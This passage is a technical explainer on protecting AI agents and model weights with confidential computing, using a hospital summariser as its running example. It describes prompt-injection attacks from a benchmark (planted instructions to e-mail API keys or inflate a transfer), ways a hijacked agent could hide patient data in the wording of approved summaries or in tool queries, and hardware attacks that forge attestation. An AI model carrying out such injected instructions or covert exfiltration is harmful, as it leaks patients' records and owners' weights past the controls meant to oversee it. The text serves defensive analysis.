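2. Level 1 attests the GPU and sets up an encrypted session with it.
3. The user attests the CPU and GPU together, much as a key broker would, and agrees on an encryption key with Omega.
4. When somebody first uses an application, Omega measures its code, model, adapters and built-in policy, and stores the hashes.
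5. After each request, Omega hashes the input, the user's policy and the result. It returns these with the stored hashes and a nonce.

The last step measures only what is new. Measuring the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, while the input and output took about 0.2. Repeating all of these measurements would add almost 26 seconds to each request.

Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a protocol verification tool, to prove that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result for that request, and no attacker on the network learned the request or the result. The proof assumes that CPU and GPU attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry where developers store their agents. It covers the protocol's design, so a bug in the Python code could still break the guarantee.

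They also list model attestation as the defence against backdoored models. It will detect a swap made after the provider registers the model, but not poisoning during training.

### Policies on tool calls, and a log

Omega checks two kinds of message, calls to tools and messages to other agents. It doesn't apply the policy to what an agent asks the language model, on the grounds that a bad plan does no harm until the agent acts on it. For the hospital's payment agent, a policy might amount to this:

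allow if service = payments AND function = pay AND account is on the approved list AND amount ≤ $10,000 AND number of calls ≤ 20

The policy language can also require the user's confirmation for a particular function. Developers write policies with blanks, and users fill in values such as the approved accounts. Omega translates the completed policy into Rego, a rule language that Confidential Containers also uses. When the agent calls a tool, the orchestrator checks the call against the policy and either forwards the call or returns an error. The limit of 20 calls requires a count that survives restarts, as does the hospital's limit on detailed outputs.

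Omega records launches, requests, policy decisions and results in an append-only log for each application. It encrypts every entry and adds a number from a protected counter, so an operator cannot restore an older log undetected. Users receive the relevant entries with their results and can check which tools the agent called.

### What Omega's tests show

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with a modified version of MCPSecBench, a benchmark for attacks on the Model Context Protocol. The protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each scenario had 20 user prompts and a malicious instruction planted in the agent's context. Mock tools reported whether the agent had called them in a harmful way. The figures are averages over ten runs with GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI.

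| Attack | Planted instruction | Success without policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | E-mail the user's API keys to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated tool calls | Buy a second guitar | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden resources | Read a file that the agent may not open | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Display the user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% |
| Altered plan | Add 1,000 to a bank transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

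The result for the altered transfer depends on a person noticing that the amount is wrong. The other zeros are less surprising because the researchers wrote each policy knowing which attack it had to stop. For example, a rule that limits e-mail to approved addresses will always block a message to any other address. The hospital, however, would have to write its rules before it knew what an attacker would try.

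It would also have to write them correctly. The paper's printed policy for the guitar permits the function "buy_item" but limits the number of calls to "but_item". This is presumably a typo in the paper, since the attack failed in the test. If the rule were enforced as printed, the count for "but_item" would stay at zero, and the agent could buy any number of guitars.

An agent can still fail at its original task after a policy blocks an attack, so an attacker who can't steal the hospital's money could still stop it from paying many of its suppliers. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal conditions, 71.2% with the malicious instruction, and 81% with both the instruction and the policy. The policy helped because the model tried something else after receiving error messages. The corresponding figures were 87%, 63% and 69% for Qwen3-32B, and 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%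 for a small DeepSeek model.

A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, against 1.67 seconds for the model's answer. Compared with giving every agent its own confidential VM, Omega started an agent about 181 times as fast, used roughly a tenth of the memory, and took 5% to 20% less time for each step of a task. Each step still took on average 7% longer than with ordinary VMs and 36% longer than with containers, not counting the time for measuring components, so the paper's claim that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential systems is too generous.

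The largest gap is that Bodea and colleagues evaluated a prototype without the privilege levels or the trusted boot. They measured separately that switching between levels takes about 0.01 milliseconds, and estimate that this would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time. That is good evidence that the isolation would add little overhead. But the tests don't show that a hijacked agent can't get around the policy check, because the part of Omega meant to prevent this was missing.

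### Approving one exact request

Omega decides whether to forward a call inside the VM, but the payment service can't tell from the call itself that anybody approved it. Das proposes attaching an approval that is valid for one exact request. The draft specifies a small test case, a payment of 100 US dollars that has to pass through a gateway:

1. The agent prepares the payment request. Nothing has happened yet.
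2. A validator examines the request together with the attestation result, the workload's identity and the current policy.
3. If it approves, the validator computes a hash of the request.
4. It signs a short-lived approval that contains the hash, the workload's identity, a reference to the attestation result, the intended gateway, an expiry time, a transaction number and a nonce.
5. The agent sends the request and the approval to the gateway.
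6. The gateway recomputes the hash from the request it has received. If the hash matches and the approval is genuine, current and unused, the gateway marks the nonce as used and releases the payment in one indivisible step.

The hash in step 3 covers everything that matters about the request:

d = SHA-256(profile version, HTTP method, server name, path, SHA-256(body), gateway, transaction number)

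If somebody changes the amount from 100 to 100,000, the hash of the body changes, so d changes and the gateway rejects the request. The gateway also rejects an approval that has already been used or was meant for another gateway. It never accepts a hash from the agent, because a hijacked agent could send the approved hash with a different payment.

The fields need a fixed encoding, or the scheme can fail even though every hash matches. If a request contains two "amount" fields, 100 and 100,000, the validator might read the first and the bank the second, but both would compute the same d from the same bytes. Das's test case avoids this by allowing only one order of fields and no extra spaces. Das leaves a general rule for web requests to later work.

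The gateway can check an approval without attesting the VM again, because the check needs only a hash, a signature and a nonce lookup. Das suggests doing the slow attestation work in advance and reusing the result. A short expiry time limits how long an approval stays valid after the facts behind it change, but the gateway still has to recheck anything that could change before the approval expires, such as whether the account is blocked.

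In the test case, the payment service can be reached only through the gateway. Das warns that the approval protects nothing if another route can produce the same effect. A hospital would have to find every such route, including an old interface that the bank keeps open for a few customers.

Nobody has shown this design working in a deployment. Das lists ten test cases and the response times that an implementation should report, but claims no published code or measurements. The components are ordinary cryptography, and there is no obvious reason why they should fail when combined. But it is uncertain whether banks, cloud providers and software companies would agree on a common format and close the other ways into their systems.

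### The hospital's destinations, phase by phase

A list of permitted destinations provides much of the restriction the summariser needs. NVIDIA's reference configuration accepts incoming connections only from an approved gateway. It permits outgoing connections to the key broker, the image registry and the NVIDIA server that provides certificates and similar supporting data, or a local cache of that data. The key broker sends attestation logs, which contain none of the data being processed, to the security monitoring system, so the VM doesn't need to connect to that system.

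That is one list for the VM's whole life. The hospital can do better by tying each destination to a phase:

| Phase | Secrets in the VM | Permitted outbound traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Boot | None | Evidence to the key broker; requests to the local cache of supporting data |
| Provisioning, before the key arrives | None | Downloads of the container and the encrypted weights from the image registry |
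| Provisioning, after the key arrives | Model key and weights | None, apart from closing the exchange with the key broker |
| Serving | Weights and patient records | Replies to the hospital's gateway; requests to the service that counts detailed outputs |
| Retired | None | None |

During provisioning, the VM should download everything it needs while the weights are still encrypted, close the connection to the registry, and only then ask for the key. Otherwise, compromised loading code could decrypt the weights and upload them to the registry.

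Closing the image registry also protects patients' records. If the registry is public, a hijacked summariser could upload a record to an attacker's account there. The phase list blocks such uploads as well as posts to the open internet, whereas NVIDIA's single list would block only the posts.

Measured software inside the VM should apply the list, because the host's firewall cannot detect when the phase changes and the operator could alter its rules. The firewall can still enforce the combined list as a second barrier. Name lookups also need to be restricted because they can leak data. If a program looks up "john-smith-diabetes.attacker.example", the query delivers the diagnosis to whoever runs that domain. The hospital can avoid this by giving the VM fixed destination addresses and no lookup service.

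Some useful features would add connections to the list. If the model key has an hourly lease, the VM has to contact the broker while serving requests. If the summariser fetches records from the hospital's database instead of receiving them with each request, it also needs a connection to the database, preferably with a read-only credential.

### What a permitted message can carry

The attacker's remaining option is to hide data in the summary itself. Suppose the hijacked program can choose between two equally good wordings at 20 points in each summary. Each choice encodes one bit, so each summary can carry 20 bits without a reader noticing. A 5 KB patient record is 40,000 bits and would fit into 2,000 summaries. An accomplice with ordinary access to those summaries could reassemble the record, even though every message went to an approved destination and was an acceptable size.

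Padding removes the information in a message's length, and sending replies at fixed intervals removes most of the information in their timing. The agent can still hide data in the wording. A second program could destroy many of the hidden bits by rephrasing every summary, but the hospital may not want software to rephrase medical text. The agent can also leak data through tool calls. Omega can restrict a search tool to one approved database, but the agent can still put a patient's name in the query.

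A cap on bandwidth limits how fast data can leave. For an amount of data S and a cap B, the shortest possible transfer takes

T = S / B

With a cap of 1 MB per second, 1 TB takes 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. The cap stretches the theft out and gives somebody time to notice, but it doesn't prevent it. Smaller amounts leave much sooner. A summariser that returns ten 2 KB summaries per second needs only 20 KB per second, so the hospital could set a far lower cap:

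| Data | Size | At 1 MB per second | At 20 KB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient record | 5 KB | 0.005 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| One million patient records | 5 GB | 83 minutes | 2.9 days |
| The hospital's model | 100 GB | 28 hours | 58 days |
| A larger model | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 579 days |

The cap is therefore much more useful to the model provider than to the patients. The provider still has to be careful about what the cap covers, because an attacker who controls ten VMs with the same model, each with its own cap, can transfer the weights in a tenth of the time. Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits also cuts the time to a quarter and often leaves a usable model.

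A limit on the total data sent is stronger than a limit on the rate, because an attacker can't send more by waiting. If the VM may send at most 10 GB before it is retired, no more than a tenth of the 100 GB file can leave in its original form. That 10 GB would allow five million summaries of 2 KB each, or two million patient records.

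## What have attacks and audits found?

A key broker releases the model key when a valid signature indicates that a genuine chip measured the hospital's VM. Several attacks on AMD and Intel processors have shown that a valid signature does not guarantee this. Auditors of a deployed AI service found a different problem: the software around the hardware measured or checked too little.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than stolen memory

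An attacker who reads the memory of the hospital's VM gets the weights and any patient records that pass through it during the attack. That loss is serious, but it is normally limited to one workload, and the attacker needs access to the machine that runs it.

An attacker who has a chip's attestation key can forge attestation reports without running a confidential VM. A forged report can contain the approved launch measurement, the newest firmware version, the broker's nonce and the attacker's own public key. Its signature is valid because the signing key is genuine. An honest key broker that follows its policy correctly then encrypts the model key for the attacker. The hospital could be deceived in the same way into sending patient records to an unprotected server.

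The damage extends to every relying party that accepts the vendor's certificates, even if its workloads have never run on the compromised chip. A broker can reduce the risk by accepting only chips on a list, but this does not help if the attacker's key came from a listed chip. The broker can also require the hospital to sign each request with a key kept on the hospital's premises.

Reading one workload's memory can be just as damaging if that workload holds a secret that many others share. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes such a case at Secret Network, a privacy-preserving blockchain that runs in SGX enclaves. All the machines that validate its transactions share one master key. The researchers extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking attestation.

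### Attacks on the memory bus

The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, but anyone who opens the server can reach the connection between the two. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, so all of that module's traffic passes through it.

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt the traffic but can recognise repeated values, and their pattern can reveal a secret key while a program is using it. Chuang and colleagues attribute this weakness to a trade-off between encryption strength and the amount of memory protected. Intel's earlier SGX on PCs had stronger encryption but protected only 512 MB, while the server version covers up to 1 TB.

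WireTap and TEE.fail exploit this weakness by observing memory traffic. BadRAM and Battering RAM redirect the traffic so that two addresses lead to the same memory, which lets the host reach protected data through an unprotected address. De Meulemeester reports in *BadRAM* that the attack costs about $10 and requires one-time access to a memory module. AMD responded with a check for duplicate addresses, but Battering RAM evades it because its interposer behaves normally during start-up and begins redirecting addresses later. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, puts its cost at under 50 euros.

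TEE.fail extended these attacks to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had cited a cost of about $170,000. They extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's verification process rated "UpToDate", meaning fully trusted. With that key, they could sign arbitrary SGX or TDX reports.

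They then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads without any TEE, by presenting a genuine GPU report from another computer alongside forged TDX evidence. The attack shows the problem of binding a GPU to a VM in practice, and it did not require a flaw in the GPU's own encryption.

The result for AMD was narrower. On Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library running inside a confidential VM, but they do not report extracting AMD's attestation key. These processors have a feature that hides a VM's ciphertext from the host's software, but not from an interposer. AMD added it because the host could otherwise exploit deterministic encryption without an interposer, in a ciphertext side-channel attack. One such attack, CipherSteal, recovers the inputs of neural networks protected by TEEs.

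Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that TEE.fail takes three minutes and also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel. That requirement would hinder a cleaner with physical access to the server, but not the hospital's operator, who already controls the host's kernel.

### Breaking attestation through software

Shen and Qin (2026) showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an attacker could steal the secret behind AMD's attestation keys without opening the server. Their attack, BadFuse, affects EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker must fully control the host's software and be able to replace its firmware, as a hostile operator can.

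AMD had designed its keys to survive a break of old firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed, and its security processor derives a separate seed for each firmware version by repeated hashing. In simplified form, the seed for version v is:

s(v) = H applied 255 − v times to s(255)

Here H is a hash function and s(255) is the root seed. Firmware at version 9 can calculate the seed for version 8 by hashing its own seed, but can't reverse the hash to find the seed for version 10. An attacker who breaks version 9 therefore can't pretend to run version 10, and a verifier can exclude them by requiring version 10.

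BadFuse recovers the root seed, from which the attacker can calculate the seed for every firmware version. Requiring newer firmware no longer helps, because the attacker can sign for that version too.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need to act on BadFuse, since the attack first has to exploit a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. This reasoning is weak, because AMD's answer to the 2021 flaw was that verifiers could recognise the old firmware by its version-specific key, and BadFuse lets an attacker forge that proof of a newer version. AMD also can't replace the faulty code, which is in permanent memory on the chip. Shen and Qin have published their exploit, but they demonstrated it only on Milan, so it doesn't show that AMD's later generations are vulnerable.

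Intel's firmware has had serious flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint review of TDX 1.5 by Google and Intel in 2025. The firmware had grown by almost 35,000 lines, partly because this version can move a running VM from one server to another. The reviewers found five vulnerabilities. The worst, which scored 7.9 out of 10 for severity, let a malicious host switch a VM into debug mode while moving it and then read all its memory, even if the VM had already passed attestation and received its secrets. The other four leaked memory belonging to the TDX firmware and scored between 4.1 and 4.4.

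Intel supplied fixes between September and December 2025. The vulnerabilities became public on 10 February 2026, after which Intel planned to begin TCB recovery, a process that lets relying parties check whether a machine has the latest updates. All five flaws were in the newest production release during the review, so a verifier that required up-to-date firmware would still have accepted a vulnerable machine. The debug-mode flaw affects only VMs that allow migration, and the hospital can check that setting in the evidence.

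Shen and Qin also list RMPocalypse, Fabricked and StackWarp among recent software attacks on SEV-SNP. RMPocalypse corrupts the table the processor uses to record the owner of each memory page. Fabricked misroutes traffic inside the chip while the machine starts, and StackWarp changes the control flow of a program inside the VM. AMD responded with firmware and microcode updates with higher version numbers, so verifiers can require the fixes.

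| Attack | Access needed | Products affected | What it exposed | Reply and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Brief access to a memory module | AMD SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP attestation | AMD added a check, which Battering RAM evades |
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeons | Attestation keys | Out of scope; no fix announced |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeons; AMD SEV-SNP | Protected memory; on Intel, also attestation keys | Out of scope; newer Xeons offer some protection |
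| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the kernel | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Intel attestation key; a program's signing keys on AMD | Out of scope; no fix planned by AMD |
| BadFuse (2026) | Control of the host's software and firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | Root seed for attestation keys | AMD sees no need for action |
| TDX migration flaw (2026) | Control of the host | TDX 1.5 VMs that permit migration | All of a VM's memory | Intel has fixed it |

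Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists Xeon 6 among the affected processor families. The eight-GPU B200 server that Asad and Grunseid tested uses Xeon 6 processors.

### Two audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta (2025) describes Private Processing as a TEE-based system that lets WhatsApp users apply AI to their messages. Its first use resembled the hospital's summariser. A language model runs in a confidential VM with an NVIDIA GPU and summarises private text that the operator's staff should be unable to read. Meta runs the service on AMD's SEV-SNP and commissioned two reviews before launch.

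The security company Trail of Bits examined the design, infrastructure and code of Meta's WhatsApp Private Processing in February 2025 (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*). It assumed an attacker inside Meta with physical access but did not attempt physical attacks. NCC Group, another security company, mainly reviewed source code (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*).

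| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 engineer-days checking fixes | 115 person-days |
| Findings | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 21 |
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4, including 2 high | None |
| Not fixed | 8, all low or informational | 5, all low or informational |

Neither team found evidence that the service gave Meta access to users' messages or kept them after processing. But several of the flaws would have let an insider make the service do either and still pass the attestation checks.

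WhatsApp's VM read configuration settings from the host after the hardware had measured the VM. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an insider could have used these settings to load malicious code and log every message. Meta now restricts which settings the VM accepts. The VM also trusted unmeasured tables in which the host describes the machine's hardware. False entries could have given a fake device access to protected memory, so Meta added a boot loader that verifies the tables. Shen and Qin cite separate research, BadAML, that used the same kind of table to run code in a confidential VM's kernel, so the weakness is not limited to WhatsApp.

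NCC Group also found that the host could give the VM extra network interfaces, through which private data could have left. Meta addressed this flaw as well.

The attestation report from Meta's server contained nothing specific to the current connection. An attacker who compromised one VM and stole its TLS keys could have used a server anywhere to replay the old report indefinitely and collect messages. Meta now includes a random value from the client in each report. This prevents simple replay, but Sardar and colleagues found that such a value doesn't stop relay attacks. NCC Group found that the client also accepted old VM images indefinitely, including any with known vulnerabilities. Meta has fixed this.

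**Weak verification.** WhatsApp's client accepted the firmware version in the attestation report without comparing it with the version in AMD's certificate. Compromised old firmware could therefore have passed as new. The client now checks the certificate, which works unless an attacker has the chip's root seed, as in BadFuse. The auditors also found that the client accepted AMD chips that didn't belong to Meta, and that the language-model servers didn't verify their GPUs' attestation.

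**Flaws in the application.** Changes to the keys in the anonymity system could have let Meta identify users. The length of the model's output could reveal something about its content, and the phone could log sensitive data.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Trail of Bits, 2025) lists eight high-severity findings. Two fall under unmeasured inputs, one under stale evidence and five under weak verification. None is a flaw in the application alone, so a team that reviewed only the summariser's code would probably have missed all eight.

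Hess and colleagues record five of the eight as resolved in their summary, so the two partly resolved ones must be among the other three: acceptance of chips outside Meta's control, VM images that outsiders can't rebuild, and unverified GPU attestation. These gaps are important for anyone copying the design because they concern which hardware and software the client trusts.

Measuring more of the input would help with some of these failures. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues) proposes recording a hash of everything that enters a protected program after launch. The user checks the hash against what they meant to send, so an input that the host has altered or added shows up as a mismatch. In tests, the method slowed the training of a small GPT-2 model by 0.47% and inference on two image-recognition models by 0.53% to 18.30%. The verifier must know all the expected inputs. The hospital knows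 which records it sends, but if one of them is a malicious referral letter, the hash will match and the attack will still work.

### Protecting a model on somebody else's premises

If the model provider lets the hospital's operator run the weights in the operator's own data centre, the operator's staff can open the server, replace its firmware and take as long as they need.

Intel and AMD still maintained that physical attacks on the memory bus are out of scope. Intel did not plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation for TEE.fail. Their position excludes the attacker with the best opportunity to steal a model provider's weights.

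Updates work better against software flaws. Once Intel has completed TCB recovery for the TDX flaws, the provider can refuse keys to machines without the fix. But an update can't repair the weakness behind TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, microcode can't change the memory encryption engine. Intel recommends an integrity-checking mode on fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as additional protection against attacks that redirect memory, such as Battering RAM. This check can't detect an attacker who only observes memory traffic, because the attacker doesn't alter anything.

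The right response to a break therefore depends on what the attacker has:

| What the attacker has | What can stop further key releases | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in replaceable firmware | Install the fix and require the new version | The provider has to stop releases until the fix arrives |
| Keys for an old AMD firmware version | Require a newer version | Fails if the attacker also has the root seed |
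| One chip's root seed | Reject that chip, or its whole generation | Somebody has to know which chip the attacker compromised |
| A working interposer in the operator's server | Stop releasing keys to that site | Replacing the stolen key alone lets the attacker repeat the theft |

None of these measures recovers weights that have already leaked. After a break, the provider should use the broker's audit record to find every key released to the affected chips, and treat the model versions those keys decrypt as exposed. The hospital should replace any database credentials that the VM held, since an attacker may have copied them along with the records.

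Guarding the site addresses the physical attacks more directly. Intel advises relying parties to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and says owners can use the platform certificates they hold to identify the machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that some deployments now verify a machine's location or permit only particular processors. Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta document each processor's chain of custody and put its servers in tamper-evident enclosures.

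Bakos Lang and colleagues were more confident that WhatsApp's service could resist hardware attacks, which they judged infeasible as long as public logs include the identities of Meta's devices. Such a log can exclude a chip that an attacker has bought and broken at home, but not one that an employee has attacked in Meta's own data centre. Two months after their report, TEE.fail also made it much harder to argue that hardware attacks are infeasible because they need specialised equipment.

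For a model provider, a list of chips and a location check mostly show that the weights are in the operator's building. That excludes outsiders, but the building's guards work for the party the provider wants to exclude. The provider would do better to own the server and control its sealed enclosure, or to use a data centre whose operator has no interest in the model. A tamper-evident seal would still reveal a theft only after it had happened, unless the server also erased its keys when opened. If the provider can't arrange any of this, it should send only models it is willing to lose.

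The nearest real precedent is in blockchain networks that let anyone contribute a machine if it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum inside TDX, and showed that a malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Like the model provider's host, the operator physically controlled a machine that others trusted because of its attestation evidence.

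### How often such failures happen

These attacks and audits don't show how often these systems fail in use, because researchers attack equipment they control and publish the attempts that succeed. Their papers show that an attack is possible and roughly what it costs, but not how many operators have tried it.

The number of audit findings is a poor measure too. NCC Group spent nearly twice as many working days on WhatsApp's service as Trail of Bits and reported fewer findings. The teams looked at different parts of the system and may have split similar problems into different numbers of findings. Neither examined AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware, and both reviewed code that Meta was still changing. Trail of Bits expects the flaws it found to recur in other TEE deployments. Its auditors are experienced and the prediction is plausible, but two reviews of one service aren't enough to test it.

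Swidowski and colleagues are among the few to report on real-world exploitation. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the five TDX vulnerabilities against its confidential VM customers. This is reassuring about those flaws in Google's cloud, but it is weak evidence about whether stolen attestation keys have been used, because a broker that accepts a forged report records an ordinary, successful key release.
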